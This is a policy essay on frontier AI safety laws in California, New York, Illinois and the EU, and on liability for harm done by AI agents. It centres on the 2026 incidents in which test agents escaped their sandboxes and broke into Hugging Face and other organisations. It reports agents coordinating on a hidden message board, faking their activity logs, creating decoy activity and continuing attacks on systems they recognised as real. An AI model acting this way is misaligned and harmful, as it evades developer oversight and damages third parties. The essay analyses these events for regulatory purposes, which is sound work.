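After Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, its sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, introduced a milder bill, SB 53. Newsom signed it in September 2025, and New York and Illinois adopted most of its wording.

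*California SB 53* (2025), as reproduced in AGORA's database of AI legislation, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total. Anyone who has trained such a model, or started to, is a frontier developer. Most of the duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

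This is a small group. CSIS cites May 2026 estimates by Epoch AI, a research organisation, that put only three models above 10²⁶ operations (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and about 15 more between the two thresholds. Developers have released many models since, so the numbers have probably grown. Companies that only use, host or build on another developer's model aren't frontier developers, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) points out about New York's version.

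All three laws are about "catastrophic risk", which means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The risk must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. Property damage includes damage to intangible property, but not a fall in the value of shares. Developers can therefore leave out of their safety plans any loss of control on the scale of the incident with Summer Yue's inbox, and many that are far worse.

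| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Signed; starts January 2027 | Signed; starts January 2027, with safety plan and audit from January 2028 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
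| Deadline if lives are in imminent danger | No separate deadline | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Outside checks | Independent evaluation under the Code, with exceptions | Optional | Optional | Yearly audit |
| Maximum fine | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per further violation | $1 million, then $3 million per further violation |

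#### The published plan

A large developer in California must write, publish and follow what the law calls a frontier AI framework. The framework must describe, among other things, how the company decides that a model has dangerous abilities, what safeguards it then applies, how it protects unreleased weights and how it responds to incidents. The company must review the framework every year. Within 30 days of making a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons for the change.

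With each new frontier model, the company must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and say how much outside evaluators were involved. Smaller frontier developers need to publish only basic facts, such as the model's release date, supported languages and intended uses. Any of these companies may black out trade secrets or security details, but must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it.

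New York's wording is a little stricter. California requires a company's framework to describe how the company "approaches" each subject, while the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires it to describe in detail how the company "handles" each one. New York also created an office in its Department of Financial Services that can add reporting requirements, a power California's Office of Emergency Services doesn't have.

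#### Models inside the company

The laws also cover models that have not been released to the public. Every three months, large developers in California must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models. Their frameworks must also address these risks, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight.

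The state receives summaries only of what the company chose to assess. In California, the company may set a different "reasonable" schedule for submitting them without anyone's consent, but officials in New York and Illinois must agree to any change. Journalists and researchers can't request the summaries, because all three states exempt these documents from their public records laws.

#### Employees who speak up

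Since the state sees so little directly, it may depend on employees to reveal a breach. California forbids frontier developers from silencing or punishing certain employees who report a violation, or a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager who can deal with it. Large developers must also let these employees report anonymously inside the company, and must give each employee who does so monthly updates on the company's response.

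An employee who sues must show that the report contributed to the punishment. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way even without the report. These rules cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A chip engineer who happened to discover a cover-up would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

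Illinois copied the anonymous channel and the ban on retaliation, but not the special rule on proof. New York's law has no whistleblower section. An early version had one, and CSIS considers its removal a missed opportunity because such protection costs little and experts widely regard it as effective.

#### Registration and audits

New York's RAISE Act was signed in December 2025, and Governor Hochul signed a negotiated amendment in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Unlike California's law, the final text bars large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without first filing a disclosure statement. This requirement resembles the register that Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly proposed, but developers must report their owners, addresses and contact people rather than facts about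 the model. The fine for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 for a full year.

Illinois's law has the same filing duty and daily fine, and it also requires independent audits of frontier developers. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) identifies it as the first state law to do so. California's SB 53 only requires companies to disclose whether they used outside evaluators, though Newsom signed separate bills on independent audits in September 2026.

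From January 2028, Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires every large developer to hire an auditor once a year. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The developer must give the auditor access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents, but may insist that the auditor read them on its premises and take no copies. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

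The auditor checks whether the company has substantially complied with the law, which mostly means whether it has a framework and follows it. If the company followed a weak framework, the auditor could recommend improvements to its procedures but couldn't fail it for the weakness. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the late start gives people about a year and a half to build auditing expertise that hardly exists yet.

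#### What a breach costs

Only the state attorney general can sue for the main penalties, so a victim of an AI incident can't use these laws to claim damages. The penalties are also small. A $1 million penalty is 0.005% of annual revenue for a company that brings in $20 billion a year, and it would take hundreds of violations to match a single fine the EU could impose.

These penalties apply only to large frontier developers. A smaller company that trains a frontier model must also report critical safety incidents, but none of the three laws sets a fine if it doesn't. Few companies will be in this position because such training costs so much, though a well-funded start-up with little revenue so far could be.

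The size of the market and the threat to a company's reputation may each matter more than the fine. Illinois lawmakers told Dougherty (2026), a reporter for Capitol News Illinois, that the three states make up roughly 40% of the American AI market, which few developers could afford to leave.

### What the rules have in common

CSIS compared the European Code and the three state laws with two state bills still under debate, the vetoed SB 1047, the voluntary safety commitments that AI companies signed in Seoul in 2024, and a framework that Anthropic recommended to legislators. All nine would have developers write a safety framework, publish at least part of it, assess their models for dangerous abilities and take steps to reduce the risks. Nearly all also include measures to secure the model weights.

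The American state laws aim to prevent mass casualties and billion-dollar losses. EU law also aims to prevent large-scale manipulation, harm to fundamental rights, environmental damage and disruption of infrastructure, and it covers more models.

The common core is better evidence of what legislators and companies could both accept than of what works, because CSIS's own history suggests that the nine sets of rules were not developed independently. They took shape together between 2023 and 2025, with many of the same experts, campaign groups and companies involved in each. Bengio, for instance, campaigned for SB 1047 before he worked on the Code.

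The provisions that legislators left out support this reading. No later bill in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan kept SB 1047's shutdown duty. An early version of New York's law would have barred companies from releasing a model that posed too high a risk, but legislators removed that clause, the only one in the law that limited the model itself.

### A plan is not a level of safety

A law that required every haulage firm to publish a speed policy for its lorries, and fined any firm whose drivers broke that policy, would be useful. Customers could compare policies, and a firm couldn't advertise caution while telling its drivers to hurry. But the law wouldn't set a speed limit, so a policy allowing 100 miles an hour would comply with it.

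Under SB 53 and the laws modeled on it, a large developer breaks the law if it fails to follow its own framework, but the law sets no minimum for what the framework must achieve. This creates a perverse incentive to promise very little, because a company that promises strict tests and misses one has committed a violation.

The companies' earlier promises strengthen the critics' case. The legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that the major developers had already published such frameworks voluntarily. CSIS cites a rating by SaferAI, an organisation that grades companies' risk management, in which the best company scored 34%. If that is roughly right, a law that makes existing practice compulsory mostly requires weak risk management.

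SB 53 makes developers' safety commitments binding. A developer that could once drop a commitment quietly must now publish the change and justify it. Frontier developers also may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they had reasonable grounds and acted in good faith. The attorney general can now sue over safety claims that break this rule, even if they were made as marketing.

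Supporters of disclosure also reply that legislators can't set a sensible minimum until they know more. In SB 53's opening findings, the legislature refers to building a "robust and transparent evidence environment" and admits that safety will depend partly on developers taking due care. The law also creates some ways to learn more. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised yearly report on critical safety incidents, and the attorney general must do the same for employees' reports. The state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definitions of "frontier model" and "frontier developer".

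This is a good argument for starting with disclosure, and it fits what Hadfield says about how little governments know. But it depends on the state receiving the evidence. Much of what the state will see is summaries that companies write about themselves, and most of the definitions of a critical safety incident require that someone has been hurt or that a catastrophe has happened. If the first yearly reports are nearly empty, legislators won't know whether that is because the models are safe or because the law doesn't cover the right events.

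In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Mythos model only to selected organisations because it was so good at finding software vulnerabilities. CSIS observes that no authority could have compelled that decision, and that another company might have released the model. Since August, the European Commission has been able to ask a developer to keep such a model off the EU market, and to fine one that refuses. But California's attorney general could act only if the release broke the company's own framework.

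### What Washington has required, and what it has only asked for

Federal policy has mostly aimed to restrain the states. An executive order of December 2025 set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and outlined ways to withhold some federal funds from states whose AI laws the administration considers onerous. The order directs federal agencies but doesn't repeal California's or New York's AI laws. New York's amendment and the Illinois law were both signed after it.

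Congress would normally have to pass a statute to override state laws directly, which lawyers call pre-emption. In 2025 it considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws and dropped it. SB 53 allows for a later attempt by stating that it does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. The three states also let developers meet state reporting duties by following an equivalent federal rule, if the state recognises one.

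In June 2026, US Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, which has no legal force. CSIS reports that it builds on the same core duties as the state laws, adds independent organisations to verify compliance, and would pre-empt state laws on AI development for three years. If Congress passed it in this form, developers would follow one set of rules instead of several, and states could not set stricter ones during that period. OpenAI has backed a different route to a national standard, in which states adopt nearly identical laws until these amount to a national rule. MultiState says the company calls this "reverse federalism".

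The federal government has relied on developers' consent to test their models. The release of Mythos led the White House to consider making companies prove that powerful models were safe before release, but the order issued in June 2026 only set up a voluntary way for companies to give the government early access. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that does this testing, has agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Also in June, export controls forced Anthropic to suspend access to its newest models, but this was an emergency use of a trade law and set no rules for developers to follow in future.

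The newest federal measure is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. The law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that the administration now uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI in general. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

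These dates put the six companies, including the chipmaker Nvidia, a year ahead of the Illinois audit duty. A company that missed them would break its promise but wouldn't break the law. Falsely claiming to have kept the promise would be legally riskier, because a materially false statement about how a company manages catastrophic risk could violate SB 53. That law is one of the state laws the federal task force might challenge.

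## Did these laws cover the AI agents that broke out of tests in 2026?

California officials concluded that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the best-known breakout of 2026. The European Commission believes its rules do apply, at least once an agent has left the test. Both positions are debatable, and the details of what happened matter to both.

### What happened

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, with some of their usual safeguards turned off. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a research prototype that the company never meant to release caused most of the trouble. GPT-5.6 Sol, which Kahn and Forlini's *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* (2026) described as the company's most powerful publicly available model, also took part.

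Each task required an agent to break into software and bring back a hidden answer. Some tasks may have no solution, and OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Agents that were stuck left the test environment, reached the internet and entered the systems of Hugging Face, which they inferred might hold the solutions. OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately, but about 1,200 of them found a message board that other agents had set up, and 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

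Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, then announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI's own alarm went off on 19 July. The company connected it to Hugging Face the next day and disclosed its part on 21 July. OpenAI had missed earlier signs. In late May, while the prototype was still in training, an OpenAI team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access, but the leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not know about the message board.

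The Record reported that Hugging Face found unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with the public models it hosts.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models entered the real systems of three organisations in six of those runs, the earliest in April. In the worst case, the model reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding with Irregular, the partner that supplied the test environment. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but the connection was open.

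Anthropic therefore considers the attacks closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models' aims. An operational failure explains how they began better than why they continued. In all four runs that affected one organisation, the model recognised that the system was real and carried on. A newer model stopped when it reached the same conclusion about a different target. Anthropic notified the organisations on 27 July, and neither of the two it reached had noticed the attacks.

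Meta disclosed a similar breakout. Mission Local also reports that Reuters later tied OpenAI to a May incident in which agents hijacked a German website.

### Four kinds of reportable incident in California

SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" after discovering it. The text that AGORA reproduces recognises four kinds:

- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or takes them without permission, in a way "that results in death or bodily injury";
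- "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk";
- "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury";
- a model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert its controls or monitoring, outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

SB 53's categories for model weights and loss of control require a report only if someone is killed or injured. No account of these incidents mentions a death or an injury, so neither category applies, even though OpenAI lost control of its agents in the broad sense. Similarly, a developer would not have to report the theft of a frontier model's weights under the model weights category unless the theft led to a death or injury.

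The catastrophic-risk category requires both a type of conduct and an amount of harm. OpenAI's agents fit the conduct part well, since it covers cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control. But the harm must also exceed 50 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion of property damage. Intangible property counts, so digital harm can qualify, though a court would have to decide what an owner has lost when an intruder copies a dataset and leaves the original in place. Nothing Hugging Face reported suggests a loss near $1 billion.

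A lawyer might argue that a catastrophic risk can materialise in part, so that a smaller loss also counts. This reading is strained because the definition of the risk includes the 50 casualties and the $1 billion.

### Was it deception?

The deception category is the only one that doesn't require harm, so it offers the best argument that OpenAI was required to report. But KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* argued that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

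The exception is narrower than that. It covers an evaluation designed to elicit "this behavior", meaning deceiving the developer, but OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking. OpenAI could reply that a test of complex attacks, run without the usual safeguards, was bound to invite some evasion. But the warning signs in May came from training runs, which an exception for evaluations doesn't obviously cover.

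Another condition for reporting under SB 53 is that the agents used deceptive techniques against OpenAI, the developer. Leaving a closed environment is not necessarily deceptive. Mission Local reported that METR and Redwood Research, two research organisations that OpenAI allowed to investigate, found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. This is better evidence of deception, and it fits the law's wording closely if the agents did it to mislead OpenAI's monitoring. *An OpenAI Model Escaped Its Sandbox and Broke Into Another Company* (Bailey, 2026) notes that the agents also produced decoy activity, but Hugging Face reported that, and SB 53 covers only deception of the developer.

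Finally, the deception must show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and wrote that without proper safeguards, capable agents can take dangerous actions that no human directed. This statement supports reporting the incident, but it is not a finding that 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage had become more likely.

State officials were less doubtful. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold". His office has also told Mission Local that SB 53 isn't meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. Bailey had written in July that the incident would not trigger reporting in California, Illinois or New York. Snow and Bailey both gave their opinions before METR and Redwood published their findings, including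 the evidence about the faked logs, on 26 August.

The official view is therefore right about three categories but overstated on the fourth, though a developer could still have decided in good faith that it didn't have to report. Anthropic's incidents are easier to classify. SB 53 almost certainly didn't cover them, because the models used an open connection and nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that they deceived the company.

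If the deception category did apply to OpenAI, the deadline would depend on when the company discovered the incident. Fifteen days from late May would have been mid-June, almost a month before the agents entered Hugging Face. But the state would first have to show that the activity in May was itself deceptive, and that the team who saw it had "discovered" an incident even though the company did not yet understand its significance.

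A report under SB 53 would not necessarily have reached the organisations that were broken into. It goes to California's Office of Emergency Services, and the public can't request it. California requires a hacked company to disclose a data breach, as KQED points out, but SB 53 doesn't require a developer to tell an organisation that one of the developer's models has broken into its systems. Two of the organisations in Anthropic's review learned about the intrusions only because Anthropic chose to look for them and contacted the organisations.

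Parts of SB 53 other than the incident rules might also apply. A developer that failed to follow its own published safety framework would have broken the law whether or not anyone was hurt. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation into the OpenAI hack. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53.

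### Why California left out near misses

The requirement for actual harm was a concession to the bill's opponents. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis from the bill's last days in the legislature, lists the concessions that narrowed the bill. One limited certain categories of critical safety incident to those that "actually result in harm". Others dropped independent audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and removed companies' assessments of internal risk from public view.

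The categories are presumably the ones that now require death or injury, though the analysis doesn't name them. Without that condition, losing control of a frontier model would be reportable, and OpenAI would have found it very hard to argue that it hadn't lost control. Anthropic supported the bill. Two industry groups opposed it even after these changes, and three more would support it only if it was amended further and would otherwise stay opposed.

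The concession conflicts with the law's stated purpose. The legislature wrote in the law's opening findings that timely reports are essential for informing authorities about "ongoing and emerging risks to public safety", and an emerging risk often hasn't hurt anyone yet.

Newsom's office replied to criticism by saying that SB 53 was designed to be updated as threats evolve. However, the law's required yearly review covers only the definitions that decide who must report, not what they must report. The legislature can change the definition of an incident at any time, but no official is required to recommend a change.

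Senator Wiener, who wrote both bills, believes SB 1047 would have covered the OpenAI incident because the bill could be triggered in several ways. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigned for SB 53, thinks SB 1047's audits and safety duties could have helped prevent such incidents. A duty to report alone would not have stopped the agents, but audits might have revealed that OpenAI wasn't using its usual monitoring on these tests.

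### New York and Illinois copied the gap

Neither New York's law nor Illinois's was in force in July, when the agents entered Hugging Face. Governor Pritzker had signed the Illinois law days earlier, on 6 July, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

The result would probably have been the same if the New York and Illinois laws had applied. Davis Wright Tremaine shows that New York's deception category has the same exception for evaluations and the same condition about catastrophic risk. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that Illinois adopted substantially the same core requirements as the other two states. New York and Illinois set shorter reporting deadlines, but these don't matter if an event doesn't have to be reported.

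Illinois sends incident reports to both the emergency agency and the attorney general, according to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026), so the official who can sue will see them directly. New York may be able to close the gap sooner than the others because its new AI office can add reporting requirements. However, a developer might dispute whether this power extends to new kinds of incident.

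### When does the EU's law begin to apply?

The dispute in Europe is mainly about when the AI Act starts to apply. The Act exempts some research and development done before a product reaches the market. Some lawyers conclude that it doesn't cover models still in testing, according to Punto Informatico, an Italian technology news site. A European Commission official said that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that they apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. The official gave Hugging Face as an example.

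This would let the Commission act on the worst cases without supervising every experiment. But it is poorly suited to duties meant to prevent incidents. If the law starts to apply only when an agent escapes, the developer can still report the incident and repair the damage, but it is too late to build a more secure test.

A stronger argument doesn't depend on the escape. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* notes that the Article 55 duty to assess and reduce systemic risks extends to a model's development. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. On this view, the company breached this duty when it set up an insecure test, and the intrusion is evidence of that breach.

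The answer may also differ between the two OpenAI models. A defence that the model was unreleased doesn't fit GPT-5.6 Sol, whose agents copied private evaluation data from Hugging Face. It fits the prototype much better, and OpenAI attributes the main intrusion to the prototype.

Another exemption, in Article 2(6), covers systems developed and used solely for scientific research and development. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, consider it narrow. OpenAI could invoke it for a prototype it never meant to sell. The Commission could answer that testing models to decide how to release products isn't done only for science.

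The duties already applied when the intrusions happened, but the Commission gained its powers to enforce them only afterwards. A company would probably contest a fine for what it did in July, but it would have a weaker defence if it had left the same risks in place since. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* reported that the unit that would use these powers had 36 people.

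The Commission has moved in steps:

- By 31 July both companies had briefed it privately, before they went public, according to officials quoted by The Indian Express.
- In August it sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies in the US, Europe and Asia. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, called this its first regulatory move under the Act.
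- In October, after consulting its scientific panel, it asked OpenAI and Anthropic about their security, outside evaluation and monitoring. It also wanted to know whether the breaches had affected organisations in the EU.
- On 24 November it received their replies, according to KultureGeek.
- On 4 December Bloomberg reported that it planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month, or possibly in January.

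A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that officials were assessing the replies. Formal proceedings would not mean that either company had broken the law. A court may eventually have to decide how far the research exemption goes. The Commission has still made more progress than California's emergency office, because it could send questions and receive answers while lawyers were arguing about whether the Act applied.

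### What happens inside the company

In January 2026, months before these incidents became public, Kwon and Casper examined how AI laws treat models that companies use internally. They compared the EU's rules, SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill, and found three kinds of gap.

California and New York both require a developer's framework to address the decision to use a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines that word, so their scope is unclear. The federal bill would allow enforcement only after a company released a system to outsiders.

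Checking at fixed times leaves another gap. Developers can retrain an internal model or connect it to new tools at any moment, while the American state laws rely on quarterly summaries and yearly reviews. By OpenAI's timeline, 68 days passed between the first message that one agent left for others, on 12 May, and the alarm on 19 July, so the whole episode could fit between two quarterly summaries.

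The remaining gap is that regulators lack information about how companies use models internally. When a company releases a model, users, journalists and competitors soon find its faults. They can't do this when a model is used internally, so a regulator may need inside information just to know what to ask for. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where US inspectors work on site, and with medicine, where companies must submit their plans before a trial begins. Hugging Face did notice its intruder, but Anthropic's incidents fit the description closely, since the evidence sat in the company's own records until Anthropic looked for it.

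Their concept of internal deployment covers systems that already do useful work for the company, not those still in development. OpenAI's prototype was in training and testing, so a law extended to internal deployment in this sense might not cover a similar breakout unless it also mentioned training and evaluation.

### Which events should a developer have to report?

On 21 August OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, asked California to amend SB 53 to strengthen it. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes the proposal, under which developers would monitor models in training or evaluation for conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and expose that party's confidential data. OpenAI also wants stronger security throughout development, to stop models from getting around a company's internal controls.

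The word "could" would cover near misses, events that might have caused serious harm but didn't. The rest of the definition is narrow and would exclude an agent that knocked a hospital's website offline without touching confidential data. Because the proposal is about monitoring, legislators would also have to add a clear duty to report the findings to the state.

OpenAI has an interest in this rule because it already requires this kind of monitoring for its most capable models and would therefore spend less to comply than a competitor that doesn't. That is a reason for legislators to write their own definition, but not to reject the idea.

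The table compares OpenAI's wording with three other possible triggers for a report.

| Event to report | OpenAI's warning signs in May | Intrusion into Hugging Face | Anthropic's incidents | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any loss of control, even without injury | Probably | Yes | Arguably | People disagree about what the term means |
| A model enters another organisation's systems without permission | No | Yes | Yes | The report comes too late for the first victim |
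| Conduct that could defeat another organisation's security and expose its confidential data | Perhaps | Yes | Yes | Companies can dispute what "could" happen |
| A model reaches the internet from a test or training run that should be closed | Yes | Yes | Yes | Many reports would concern harmless events |

Unplanned internet access is the most useful early trigger, because engineers can confirm it from network records without deciding what the model was trying to do or how much damage it might have caused. Legislators could add a stricter duty for actual intrusions, including telling the victim promptly.

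The number of reports would depend heavily on which events legislators required developers to report. Anthropic found unauthorised entry in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, and an agency could easily handle reports at that rate. Runs in which a model only reached the internet may be more common. If developers also had to report every attempt to cheat on a task, a small office would soon have more reports than it could read. It could ask for a periodic count of minor events and a full report only when a model crossed a boundary between the test and the outside world.

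Near-miss reports are also sensitive because a useful one may describe a security flaw that nobody has fixed yet. A collection of them would be valuable to a hacker. SB 53 already keeps incident reports out of public records, but the state would also need to store near-miss reports securely and might have to let companies omit technical details until they have fixed the flaw.

SB 53's reporting deadline starts when a developer discovers an incident, so requiring developers to report near misses, and penalizing those that don't, could give them an incentive to check their records less carefully. A duty to monitor would remove much of that incentive. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but these tests had no such monitoring. Legislators could also reduce penalties for companies that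 report promptly, though this would weaken the deterrent against careless testing.

Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI was the first major developer to ask for changes to the law, but it made the request when the legislative session was about to end. The company later backed bills on independent safety assessments and standards for AI auditors, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation*.

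An audit can reveal problems that a company has failed to report, if the auditor can look in the right place. METR and Redwood could examine only 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had seen irregular behaviour in May. They also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards and response had worked. OpenAI could set those terms because it had no obligation to give them access.

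## Who is liable when an AI agent does purely digital harm?

The victim of a computer intrusion by an AI agent can't claim damages under the US state laws on frontier models and must rely on older laws on computer crime, negligence and defective products. A hypothetical case shows what those older laws do and don't cover.

A publisher has licensed 200 wedding photographs and asks its AI agent to download them, but the link has expired. The agent finds a flaw in the server of the company that hosts the pictures and uses it to break in and copy the files, corrupting the database that matches pictures to accounts. The host's service is down for a week, though every machine still works and nobody is hurt.

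The host spends $150,000 on investigation and repairs and refunds $50,000 in fees. Its customers are 400 self-employed photographers, who can't deliver or sell anything that week and lose $2,500 each. Five hundred couples had also stored private copies of their wedding pictures there, and each pays a specialist $200 to rescue the files. The losses total $1.3 million, and unless somebody intended the break-in, the victims probably can't recover most of that money.

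| Who loses | Sum | Negligence claim in California | EU product liability | Negligence claim in England |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The host | $200,000 | Perhaps | No | Perhaps |
| The photographers | $1 million | Probably not | No | Probably not |
| The couples | $100,000 | Uncertain | Probably, if the agent was defective | Uncertain |

### Whose intent counts

The main American law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), can cover purely digital harm. It defines "damage" as any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, so a corrupted database qualifies (govinfo, *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure § 1030*). The difficulty is intent, because the offences that best fit this case apply to someone who "intentionally accesses" a computer without authorisation and then takes information from it or damages it.

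The agent itself can't be liable under the Act. On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, decided a dispute between Amazon and Perplexity, whose web browser includes an AI assistant that can shop for users. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), the court held that the Act punishes only persons, and that the assistant, "however advanced", is a tool. The court found that the user had accessed Amazon's site and Perplexity had not, because Perplexity's servers never communicated with Amazon's. The judges added that they were not creating a new legal regime for AI agents.

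On that reasoning, the publisher accessed the host's server, since the agent was its tool. But the publisher didn't do so intentionally if it never expected a break-in. If the agent ran on its developer's computers and contacted the host from there, a court might decide that the developer accessed the server instead, and the developer had probably never heard of the host.

A different instruction could change the result. According to Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026), a user who tells an agent to hack is as guilty as one who hacks with any other tool. If the user gives a vague order to an agent with known hacking skills, a court may ask whether the break-in was foreseeable. A company that deliberately avoids learning how its agents get results may also be "wilfully blind", which courts can treat as knowledge. Even that might not be enough here, because the Act requires intention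 for these offences, and knowing that something may happen isn't the same as intending it.

In *AI Gone Rogue*, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) see a plausible case against a company that disables an agent's safeguards and leaves it connected to the outside world, as OpenAI did before its agents entered Hugging Face. They point to a part of the Act that requires only recklessness about the damage, but a prosecutor would still have to prove that somebody intended the unauthorised access.

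Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, asks why nobody has charged OpenAI and how the incident differs from the Morris worm, another experiment that escaped the lab. Intent is also the best answer to these questions. Robert Morris's self-replicating program spread through university, government and military computers in 1988, and an appeals court upheld his conviction. Morris hadn't planned the damage, but he had written the program to get into other people's machines. OpenAI meant its agents to break into test systems, which it was entitled to attack. A prosecutor would need other evidence, such as what managers knew about earlier escapes, to prove that OpenAI intended anything more.

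No court had ruled on an autonomous intrusion of this kind when Cohen and colleagues wrote in August. An executive order of June 2026 directed the Justice Department to prioritize AI-enabled hacking but did not broaden the Act's scope.

Intent matters to the victims too, because they can sue under the same Act only if somebody has violated it. A violation that causes losses of at least $5,000 in a year is enough. The Act's definition of "loss" includes revenue lost because of an interruption of service, so its wording might cover the photographers' $1 million. The Act expressly rules out claims for negligently designed software.

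Some critics would rather change the criminal law. In Common Dreams, Les Leopold argues that executives would take safety more seriously if they could go to prison for their systems' break-ins. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* raises the possibility of an offence of negligently or recklessly releasing a system that can do real cyber harm, which Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 may lack. The crime would then be the decision to run the agent, so prosecutors would not have to prove who intended the break-in. Recklessness seems the better threshold, because a negligence offence could criminalise an office manager for wording an instruction badly.

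### Carelessness and foresight

If nobody intended the break-in, the host can still sue for negligence. It has to show that the defendant owed it a duty of care, did not take reasonable care, and so caused a kind of loss that courts compensate.

Under the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), or AB 316, a defendant who developed, modified or used AI may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously, so the publisher can't defend itself by blaming the agent. But the law still lets defendants present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. The publisher can therefore make nearly the same argument by saying that nobody would expect an agent to break into a server over an expired link.

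*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) explains why the publisher's defence may work. Legal responsibility for a human agent or a machine depends on which risks a person could foresee and what precautions they took. The publisher chose only the goal, which was lawful. The paper also cites the view that many, perhaps most, AI errors are unforeseeable unless the system is explainable.

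Whether the harm was foreseeable depends largely on how broadly a court describes the event. California's courts ask whether people could foresee the general sort of event. Nobody could have predicted that this agent would find this flaw in this server, but since July 2026 anyone who follows the news has known that agents sometimes break into computers to finish a task. Each publicised breakout should make it harder to argue that the harm was unforeseeable. That defence will probably last longer for a small business using an ordinary office agent than for a developer whose own tests have gone wrong.

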